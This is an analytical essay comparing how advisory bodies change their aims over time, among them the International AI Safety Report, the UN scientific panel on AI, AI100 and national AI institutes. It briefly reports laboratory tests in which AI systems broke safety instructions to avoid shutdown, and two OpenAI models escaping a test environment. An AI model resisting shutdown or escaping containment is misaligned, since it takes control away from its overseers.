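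The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), published in February 2024, sets out the rules for producing the report. The chair appoints the writers and makes the final decisions on scope and wording. An Expert Advisory Panel, nominated by governments and international organisations, comments on drafts. If the panel's members cannot agree, the chair decides, and any remaining objections can be noted in a footnote or an appendix.

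Britain modelled these rules partly on those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), according to a UK government press release. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, but under these rules they cannot block a sentence. This protects the text from diplomatic bargaining but gives one scientist a great deal of power.

The *International AI Safety Report* can also continue if a government stops taking part in its advisory panel. The United States had a nominee on the panel in January and July 2025, according to the UK government's membership list for the report. By February 2026 it had none, and it is unclear why.

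### From thirteen risks to eight

The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) drew on 96 experts and gave thirteen risks a section each. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has eight such sections.

| | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content, manipulation, cyber-attacks, biological and chemical weapons | The same four |
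| Malfunctions | Unreliability, bias, loss of control | Unreliability, loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Jobs, the research gap between countries, market concentration, the environment, privacy, copyright | Jobs, human autonomy |

Bengio wrote in his foreword that, after "extensive consultation", the team had narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI can do. He said they did so because high uncertainty at the frontier makes careful analysis especially useful, and because the new UN panel would cover the broader concerns.

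Because of this change, the four kinds of malicious use rose from 31% of the risk sections in 2025 to 50% in 2026, although the list of them stayed the same. Loss of control rose from about 11% to 15% of the pages on risks, even though its coverage fell from ten pages to eight. Anyone who looked only at these shares would wrongly conclude that the writers had become more worried about both, which is the same mistake as in the invented counting example.

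Bengio, the chair, announced the narrowing and gave his reasons, so it was not drift. Britain could still have redirected the report. Ministers had removed bias from the AI Security Institute's remit a year earlier, and under the 2024 rules the secretariat meets the chair regularly and advises him. But Bengio's explanation is more likely, because the Bletchley Declaration had already distinguished frontier dangers from fairness and privacy, and the new edition also dropped copyright and the environment, which the ministers' instruction did not mention.

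The earlier widening of scope is harder to explain. The first edition covered copyright and energy use, although neither the founding statement nor the 2024 rules mention them. Bengio had the power to add both subjects and presumably did. In that sense, the 2026 edition returned to the original plan.

Other changes should make the series easier to follow. Each section now lists what is new since the previous edition. The chapter on future capabilities presents four OECD scenarios for 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. The report also includes forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP. There is more continuity in membership than between AI100's first two panels, as 13 of the 28 members of the safety report's 2025 writing group also wrote for the 2026 edition.

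The team has trouble keeping up with the field. It finished writing the first edition on 5 December 2024, before OpenAI published early results for its o3 model. Bengio added a note acknowledging that o3 had passed a test of abstract reasoning that he had thought out of reach until recently. This is an unusually clear example of learning because the date, the evidence and the person who changed his mind are all on record. The team has since added shorter updates between editions, beginning in October 2025 with an update on capabilities (*International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025).

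### The rules of the UN panel

The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI on 26 August 2025 without a vote. Under its resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel's 40 members are to assess research on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI. They must produce one summary report a year that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and they may add briefs on particular themes.

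The Secretary-General issues an open call with published criteria and recommends 40 people, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

Candidates must disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so. The resolution does not bar people with conflicts of interest or require the UN to publish the disclosures. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reported that, when the experts were appointed, Ukraine raised a possible conflict involving one whom Russia had nominated. Outsiders can't judge such a complaint without seeing what the expert declared.

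The UN panel's mandate was drafted over several months, and the drafts are public, which is rare among the bodies compared here. The first draft, from March 2025, called for an annual report on "key AI research trends", according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025). The final text calls for a report on opportunities and risks instead.

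The exclusion of military AI also became stricter. In the second draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the words "non-military domain" only described an earlier UN agreement. Negotiators applied them to the resolution itself in the third draft, and to everything the panel does in the draft of 17 July. A later panel could not easily justify writing about autonomous weapons by claiming that its founders had overlooked the subject.

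### The preliminary report of July 2026

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its first findings on 1 July, after one three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. According to the United Nations (2026) press release, this report is preliminary and a full one is planned for 2027. The complete text of the preliminary report is on the panel's UN website.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) defines a balanced analysis as one without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism. It describes AI's potential benefits as enormous. For example, AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and the screening worked because an existing care network made sure that patients got treatment. The report also warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods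 for managing its risks may lead to catastrophe.

By a rough count, five of the report's eight headline findings concern problems, such as the concentration of AI in a few companies. Two, on AI agents and on human rights, are mixed, and only one is mainly about how to make AI useful. This emphasis on problems may reflect the evidence rather than bias, but the definition of balance includes no method for checking.

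The haste shows in places. According to the summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. In the chapter on the economy, the figure is roughly 60% compared with 1940 and applies only to the United States.

The members also came close to breaking the rule against prescribing policy. They wrote that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", and that a ban on all generative AI for minors would conflict with its good uses in schools and healthcare. They also described a UN platform as a promising place for governments, scientists and AI companies to talk. The rule is as hard to follow as the Dutch council's distinction between "information" and "advice", because a finding that a safeguard works already suggests using it.

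### What each mandate lets a panel say

The two panels present open models differently. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that these models help researchers and smaller companies, but their summary introduces them as a source of "distinct challenges", because nobody can recall a model after its release and users can remove its safeguards. The UN panel describes the same dangers, but it begins by calling open-source AI a critical pillar of modern technology, and it explains how developers in poorer countries have adapted open models to predict crop yields and read medical images. The panels hardly disagree about the facts, but a minister who read only one report could favor a different policy from a minister who read only the other.

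A mandate that includes opportunities also changes which results are worth reporting. The UN panel describes an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students using an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in maths practice but worse when tested later. With a tutoring system that gave hints instead of answers, they did 127% better in practice and the later harm was smaller. For a panel on risk, the main finding is that chatbots can weaken learning, and the safety report warns that reliance on AI can weaken critical thinking. The UN panel had more reason to discuss the tutoring system in detail because its mandate includes benefits.

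A panel limited to risk cannot weigh a danger against what people would lose by avoiding it. If a hospital's AI system misses some cancers but finds many more than doctors would alone, an accurate list of its failures is a bad guide to whether the hospital should use it. Bengio's team has acknowledged in its reports, including the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), that they do not try to assess AI's benefits fully.

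A panel with a broad mandate tends to cover each subject in less depth. The UN panel covered seven fields in fewer than 40 pages, while the 2026 safety report has about 130 pages between its introduction and its conclusion. Governments also ask a panel with a broad mandate to take up their concerns. China urged the UN panel to treat help for countries with little AI capacity as a "core issue", and Iran asked that developing countries be heard. The panel did write at length about the gap between countries, though its members may have chosen the subject independently of these requests.

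The two panels overlap in people and ideas, so a conclusion they share has weaker support than one reached by two separate groups. At least five of the UN panel's 40 members, including Bengio, also worked on or advised one of the two full safety reports. The head of the UN panel's secretariat, Amandeep Singh Gill, has represented the UN on the safety report's advisory panel. The UN panel also cites the 2026 safety report repeatedly and borrows its idea of an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act on thin evidence or wait until it may be too late.

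### Too alarmed or too cautious?

When the General Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, the United States objected. Its representative said it would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" and criticized the "nontransparent" way the UN had chosen the panel, the Inquirer reported. The first complaint is weak, because the panel has no authority over anyone and may not even recommend a policy. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, responded to the second by saying that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. But the resolution required him to publish only the criteria, so outsiders cannot tell why these 40 people were chosen.

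The panel's text is more measured than the statements at its launch, which critics could cite as evidence that the panels are too alarmed. Ressa said that the risks to societies, to security and "to our species" were too high. Bengio said that science could not guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, but this is true of many technologies and proves little by itself. The text gives better reasons for concern, such as laboratory tests in which AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It also describes several areas, including the effect on jobs, where the members could not draw confident conclusions.

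The range of people behind the safety report is another answer to the charge of alarmism. Its senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is a normal technology and doubts such warnings.

The record better supports the opposite charge, that the panels are too cautious. Bengio's note on o3 shows that the first safety report was out of date before it was published. In February 2026 his team wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, and five months later OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment. The team could fairly reply that the escape did not meet its definition of loss of control, which requires that there be no clear way to regain control. It had also warned that such capabilities were improving.

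Both mandates require caution about policy and leave the conclusions to others. At the UN panel's launch, Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026), advice the panel itself could not have given. Oxford's AI governance researchers had wanted the panel's working groups to report every six months, but the General Assembly settled on one report a year, with optional briefs and up to two updates to its members.

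### How later drift would show

The UN panel has published only one report, so it is too early to find drift there. The safety report has existed for three years and has had one large change of scope, which was made openly. The two bodies' rules will make some later changes easy to see and others hard.

| | Safety report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the scope | The chair | The General Assembly |
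| Disagreement | Advisers may add a footnote or appendix | "Broad consensus", with no rule on recording dissent |
| Membership | The chair chooses the writers for each report | All terms end on 11 February 2029 |
| Support | Britain provides the secretariat | Gifts from named donors |

Changing the UN panel's mandate would require a public vote or at least a public text. But the mandate is so broad that the panel's balance between opportunities and risks could shift a long way without such a change. Its members choose the subjects of their briefs and have no fixed questions like AI100's. They have also offered to take on new tasks set by governments, so some changes may be redirection by governments rather than drift.

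The end date will make it harder to interpret changes between the panel's reports. If most of the 40 members leave together in 2029, a more pessimistic or more optimistic report in 2030 might reflect new authors, as probably happened with the French reports on 1985. Staggered terms would have let readers check whether the members who stayed had changed their minds.

The safety report has the opposite weakness because Bengio has chaired every edition. A slow change in his views could enter the report through his choice of writers and topics, and the rules do not require him to publish the advisory panel's minutes. The advisers' right to a footnote is the best safeguard. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) page, Britain has promised to run the secretariat only until the countries involved agree on a permanent international home. Such a move would be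 easy to date.

The scopes of the two bodies now depend on each other. Bengio's team left bias, privacy and the environment to the UN panel. The panel has taken them up, though it mentions copyright only in passing. At a review in the session that opens in September 2027, the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference. If it lets the panel lapse, neither body will review those subjects, though nobody will have decided that they no longer matter.

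## Why the bodies changed: the causes compared

Nine of the standing bodies changed their aims or tasks, and three of them did so twice.

| Body | Founding aim | Later aim | When | Who caused it | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Commission on the Year 2000 | Spot problems early and offer choices | Guard against a breakdown of shared values | 1967–76 | Bell and some colleagues | Mostly drift |
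| French groups on 1985 | Prepare a desirable future | Cope with outside pressures and reshape attitudes | 1964–72 | New authors, after May 1968 | New authors, some learning |
| Dutch council (method) | Predict Dutch society in 2000 | Study broad themes | 1977–88 | Its members | Learning |
| Dutch council (time span) | Inform long-term policy | Advise on more immediate problems | 1990s | Unclear | Probably drift |
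| Swedish secretariat (host) | Serve the prime minister and public debate | Do research outside the prime minister's office | 1974–80 | Governments and parliament | Redirection |
| Swedish secretariat (outlook) | Shape Sweden's future | Adjust to the world economy | About 1977–82 | Its researchers | Mostly learning |
| New Zealand's Commission for the Future | Study the long term and promote debate | The same, plus warnings of disaster | 1981–82 | Staff and a working group | Learning and choice of subject |
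| AI100 | Help bring about the benefits of AI | Weigh hopes against dangers | 2016–21 | Its standing committee | Mostly redirection |
| British AI institute (remit) | Guard against many kinds of harm | Guard mainly against security threats | February 2025 | The technology secretary | Redirection |
| British AI institute (emphasis) | Test for loss of control, among other risks | Warn that oversight may fall behind | 2026 | Its directors | Learning |
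| American AI institute | Define and reduce the risks of AI | Test for security risks and promote American dominance | June 2025 | The commerce secretary | Redirection |
| International AI Safety Report | Review the risks of frontier AI | The same, after a broader first edition | February 2026 | Bengio | Open decision by the chair |

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), LEAP and the UN panel are missing from this comparison because nobody has documented a change of aims in any of them. Only the American commission's change of direction and the Dutch council's loss of interest in the long term look mainly like drift. The French groups are hard to classify because different people wrote the two reports, so perhaps nobody changed their mind. The safety report is also hard to classify because Bengio narrowed it openly, but without a government order or new evidence about AI.

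### Lost hopes and failed forecasts

Andersson attributes the change in the American case to the members' loss of a shared picture of a good future. She told Knatz that from 1967 and 1968 onwards the commission had no common idea of the American future, and that Bell kept trying to reconcile its members' views. People who cannot agree on what to build may still agree on what to prevent, so such a body could come to focus on prevention without choosing to.

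That fits Bell well but the other members less well, because they had agreed from the start not to seek a consensus. They never had a shared picture to lose, though many may have lost hope of finding one.

Members of the Dutch council could not agree on an ideal future either, but they published Christian, liberal and socialist versions and later turned to broad themes. The Swedish researchers lost faith in their country's power to shape its future and mostly recommended that it adapt. A body that loses a shared hope seems to give up its old aim, but the loss doesn't determine what replaces it.

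Failed forecasts best explain the Dutch council's first change. Andersson and Keizer conclude that the failure of the council's method made prediction less respected as a form of policy advice. The council never again tried to predict the country's future, though it published an overview of futures studies in 2010.

A failed forecast is unlikely to have changed Bell's commission. According to a library description of the Daedalus volume, the commission did not believe that anyone could "predict" the future, and looked instead for structural changes with long-term effects. AI100 kept its purpose after a bad forecast. Its 2021 panel misjudged how far deep learning would go, and the next panel asked why but still answered the same standing questions. A failed forecast probably changes a body's aims only if forecasting was its main purpose, which makes LEAP the most exposed of the AI bodies.

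### New governments and new members

Politicians who set up an agency cannot watch everything it does, and it may depart from what they intended. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast explained how this can happen, and how legislators try to prevent it, in two articles from 1987 and 1989. Their later survey, *The Political Economy of Law*, written under the joint pen name McNollgast, describes their approach as a form of game theory in which the players move in turn.

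Suppose policies lie on a scale from 0 to 10. The House of Representatives wants 3, the Senate wants 5 and the president wants 7, and they pass a law at 5. An agency that would like 9 can carry out the law as if it were set at 7, because the president will veto any attempt to move it back. (The example ignores Congress's power to override a veto.) If the agency went all the way to 9, all three would prefer 7 and could agree on a new law. The agency can therefore depart from the law, but only as far as the position of whichever of the three is closest to its own view.

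The scholars proposed writing procedures into the law beforehand. In a passage that Wikisum's *McCubbins, Noll, and Weingast* reproduces, they argued that if an agency has to collect and publish information, politicians can threaten it more effectively, and citizens and courts bear some of the cost of enforcement. The Dutch council's founding act of 1976 contains several such rules, although it predates the first article by eleven years.

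In the cases compared, however, founders had more to fear from later politicians than from their own experts. New governments redirected both AI institutes within a few years. In a reply to the 1989 article, Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle had warned that rules that keep an agency responsive to politicians can also expose it to their successors. Political interference was harsher in Eastern Europe. In the interview with Knatz, Andersson recalls that many attempts there to think about and plan the future were crushed after the Prague revolt of 1968, because the idea of several possible futures challenged the regimes.

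A change of government is not always the cause. Robert Muldoon was prime minister both when New Zealand set up its Commission for the Future and when it abolished the commission. The Swedish researchers had begun to lose confidence before a new government decided to move them. Party control changed several times while OTA was operating, without any known change in its aims.

The Ford Foundation's dealings with Bertrand de Jouvenel are closer to the problem McCubbins, Noll and Weingast described. Ford paid for his Futuribles project to study the future of democratic institutions in several countries, but he soon became more interested in the theory of conjecture. Andersson reports that people at the foundation complained he had strayed from its goal, and that Ford did not renew the grant when it expired in 1967. The complaints may not have been decisive, since one she cites dates from August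 1962, years before the grant expired. She also mentions another scholar's suggestion that American interest in France faded after President de Gaulle's break with NATO in 1966.

New members can change a body even if its host leaves it alone. They are the most likely explanation for most of the difference between the two French reports. They cannot explain the change in the American commission, because Bell was chairman throughout and changed his own mind. At AI100, new authors explain only part of the change, because the committee that brought them in had also rewritten their instructions, so their arrival was partly a result of the change.

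### Narrowing the work to survive

In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), the sociologist Philip Selznick described how an organisation can give up part of its purpose to survive. He studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity in the American South. To win local support, the agency let the region's agricultural colleges run its farm programme. The colleges were close to an organisation of better-off farmers, and the agency came to side with them against other federal farm programmes. It also gave up much of its plan to keep the land around its reservoirs in public hands.

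Selznick called this co-optation: an organisation brings outsiders into its leadership or policy-making to avert a threat, and they influence what it does. In *On Sustaining Research Agendas* (2015), a reprinted talk for the book's fiftieth anniversary, he warned against letting co-optation compromise too many of an organisation's goals. *Power Plays*, a later study, re-examines his account and puts more emphasis on open conflict and domination, so the outsiders' influence may have been more overt than his term suggests.

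The Swedish government tried something similar in 1975. It answered critics by giving parliament a representative in the secretariat, but the secretariat still left government five years later.

The Dutch council of the 1990s, which faced talk of dissolution, fits the survival explanation best. But nobody has shown that its members changed their subjects to avoid dissolution, and the change may not have lasted. In an external evaluation, *Ruimte voor bezinning*, Subramaniam, Denktaş and colleagues (2023) concluded that the council was the only Dutch advisory body to give strategic, long-term advice across all fields of policy.

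That verdict calls for some caution, because the council commissioned the evaluation and appointed the committee, and 16 of the 40 people the committee interviewed worked at the council. The interviews also show that the council was still under pressure to narrow its work. Many interviewees wanted recommendations that ministries could carry out at once, which one called "bite-sized chunks". Others thought such advice would make the council a plaything of political interests.

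New Zealand's Commission for the Future is a clear counterexample. It began a series on disasters when people already expected it to close, and it is unlikely to have chosen that subject to please ministers.

Robert Merton, another sociologist, described a less deliberate way for an organisation to lose its purpose. In "Bureaucratic Structure and Personality" (1940) he argued that officials first follow rules because the rules serve some end, and later follow them for their own sake, which he called the displacement of goals. One of his examples was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who had flown for Admiral Byrd's American expedition to Antarctica. Officials refused him citizenship because the expedition had interrupted his five years of continuous residence in the United States.

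An advisory panel could change in the same way if it kept producing reports on schedule without asking whether they were useful. None of the nine bodies is a good example of this, and the Dutch council did the opposite when it gave up a method it had spent years on.

### A more dangerous world

Perhaps the advisers became more worried because the risks had grown. The British AI institute's directors had good grounds for their warning in November 2026, because their own tests showed AI systems completing longer and longer cyber tasks without help.

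How a body responds to danger also depends on its government's priorities. In 2025 the British and American institutes faced much the same AI models. The British government kept loss of control in its institute's remit, while the American government left it off its list of examples and told its institute to resist foreign regulation.

Andersson argued in 2012 that even the confident forecasters of the 1950s and early 1960s were preoccupied with threats they could not foresee. If she is right, they were already looking for dangers before the upheavals of 1968 gave them new things to fear. This is also a difficulty for her own account of the American commission, in which guarding against dangers appears mainly as a late development.

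A body's reports can also sound more alarmed when its members are no more worried than before, as happened with the International AI Safety Report when Bengio's team dropped some of its topics.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

Nine bodies are too few to separate the effects of six causes, especially when several causes coincide. When a British minister changed the institute's remit in 2025, the country had a new government and AI models had become more capable. France went through a political upheaval between one report and the next, and the second report had a new chairman and new authors.

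More seriously, most of these bodies attracted attention because they changed. Suppose that the government changes within ten years for 80 out of 100 advisory bodies, and that 30% of bodies change their aims whether or not they get a new government. Of the 30 that change their aims, 24 will have had a new government. Anyone who studied only those 30 would find a new government in 80% of cases and might take it for the main cause, although it had no effect. Survivorship bias adds to the problem. OTA is a useful counterexample, but a single case cannot correct for either bias.

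The historians have views of their own. Andersson, who wrote or co-wrote the main comparative accounts of the American, French, Dutch and Swedish bodies, is openly critical of the field. In *The Future Factory* (2019), she wrote that it had changed in "sometimes disturbing ways" and had accommodated itself to the market for paid advice. Raskin attacked the American commission from the left. Cazes had worked for the French planners, and Keizer and Hirsch Ballin for the Dutch council, so they had reasons to be generous to those bodies.

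Political views make independent checks of an account more important, though they do not make it wrong. For Sweden, Andersson's account can be checked against that of Haikola, who disagrees with her on several points, although she was the official opponent at his thesis defence. For the United States, the printed transcripts of 1965 and 1966 allow some checking, but the later years are harder to check. In 2012 Andersson reported that the American Academy had closed Bell's records to researchers indefinitely. She has since used some of the commission's papers, but if access is still restricted, others cannot easily test her reading of them.

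Another possible objection is that a commission of social thinkers has little in common with an institute that tests software. Bell and his colleagues held the values that students were rejecting, so it is hard to say how much of their alarm came from evidence and how much from hurt. The British institute measures how long a task an AI system can complete, and another laboratory can repeat the test. This makes it much easier to tell whether the institute's views changed because it learned something or because its mood changed.

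This objection is strong for test results. It is weaker for the choice of what to test, since the British government did not decide to leave bias to other programmes because of any measurement. It also hardly applies to AI100 or the UN panel, whose members write about work, inequality and public life much as the older commissions did.

### Safeguards and their costs

| Safeguard | Where it exists | What it does | Cost to learning |
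|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | Dutch council, UN panel | Brings in new members at known dates | People who understood an earlier mistake leave |
| Expiry date | Temporary Dutch councils | Makes someone decide whether the work should go on | Too little time to check long forecasts |
| Fixed questions | AI100, and in part LEAP | Lets readers compare answers on the same subject | Less room for new subjects |
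| Required government reply | Dutch advisory councils | Makes ministers state a position | Attention shifts from content to deadlines |
| Published reasons | AI100, British institute, safety report | Separates open decisions from drift | Members may avoid changes they would have to defend |

Requiring ministers to reply to advice has the longest record. In the 1990s the Netherlands cut its external advisory councils from 119 to about 20 permanent ones. It also extended the duty to reply, which had covered only a few councils, including the WRR, to all those that remained. Ministers had to respond to most advice within three months. In 2012 the government proposed to abolish the duty. Raad van State (2013) contains the objections of the Council of State, which advises on bills, and the government's answer.

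The government relied on three evaluations of the system. The second found that ministers often missed the deadline and that a reply made little difference to whether anyone used the advice, while good contact between the council and the ministry mattered much more. In the third, 75% of respondents from the councils but only 44% of those from the ministries rated the effectiveness of the advice as adequate or good. Two of the evaluations also found that the deadlines made being on time seem more important than the content, which closely resembles Merton's displacement of goals.

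The Council of State read the evidence differently. It argued that a reply lets parliament debate the advice, because it shows what the government thinks. It also noted that the third evaluation had recommended dropping the deadline but keeping the duty to reply. The Council's reading is better because, although the evaluations show that a forced reply does not make ministers follow advice, it can still hold them to account.

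The duty was still in force in 2024. In Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024), the education minister told the lower house on 26 June that the deadline for answering a report of 25 March had passed and that a reply was on its way. Deadlines can also limit how much advisers write. Another document from the Tweede Kamer records that the agriculture minister planned to discuss with the council on animal affairs a limit of five opinions a year, so that the ministry could answer in time. The council had averaged fewer than four a year, so the limit would have had little effect on its output, but it would have fitted the council's work to the ministry's capacity.

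None of this shows that replies prevent drift. The WRR had a right to a reply throughout the 1990s, when it seems to have drifted. Its members' five-year terms did not prevent this apparent drift either, since prime ministers could choose the next chairman.

Drift is easier to detect when fixed terms are staggered. Suppose a panel has ten members who serve five years each. If two leave every year, six of the original ten are still there after two years, and readers can see whether those six have changed their minds. If all ten leave together, as the UN panel's members may in 2029, readers cannot make that comparison.

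An expiry date makes it harder for a body to continue out of habit. Dutch law limits temporary advisory councils to four years, and Ford's grant to Futuribles had a similar effect. But an expiry date is a serious drawback for anyone who studies the distant future. The Dutch council published its failed survey in 1977 and did not fully explain what had gone wrong with such studies until 1988, long after a four-year council would have closed. A regular review that can end a body, but does not do so automatically, would preserve more of what the body has learned.

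It is too early to say whether fixed questions work, since AI100 and LEAP have only begun to repeat theirs. Fixed questions will not stop a panel from changing its views, nor should they. The two extra subjects in each AI100 report reduce the drawback of keeping questions fixed.

Published reasons have been the most useful of the five, at least for identifying what happened. The changes at AI100 and the British institute are fairly easy to classify because they were announced and explained. Bengio's stated reasons rule out drift at the safety report, although its change was not clearly redirection or learning either. Nobody explained the Dutch council's change in the 1990s, so it can only be classified as probably drift. Stated reasons can also mislead. Peter Kyle said that the British institute's work would not change when he was in fact changing it, but he had put his decision in writing,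 so readers could compare it with his claim.

A general procedure for choosing subjects does not explain why a body chose a particular one. Drift would most easily enter the Dutch council's work through this choice, because the council selects its own subjects and, according to Tweede Kamer (2022), receives more suggestions than it can take up. An appendix to WRR's *Zelfstudie t.b.v. Evaluatiecommissie Subramaniam* (2023) explains how it selects them. Some of the people Subramaniam and colleagues interviewed still did not know why it had picked certain subjects and not others.

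Regular evaluations could help, and Dutch advisory councils already conduct them. The law requires councils such as the Rli, which advises on the environment and infrastructure, to evaluate themselves every four years (Rli, *Aanbieding raadsevaluatie 2020-2024*, 2024). The WRR has no such duty, but it has reviewed its own work at the end of every term since it began and has added an outside committee since 2000. However, each review mainly covers the latest term, so a council that drifted slightly each term could pass every review. To find drift, an evaluator would also have to read the reports from the 1970s.
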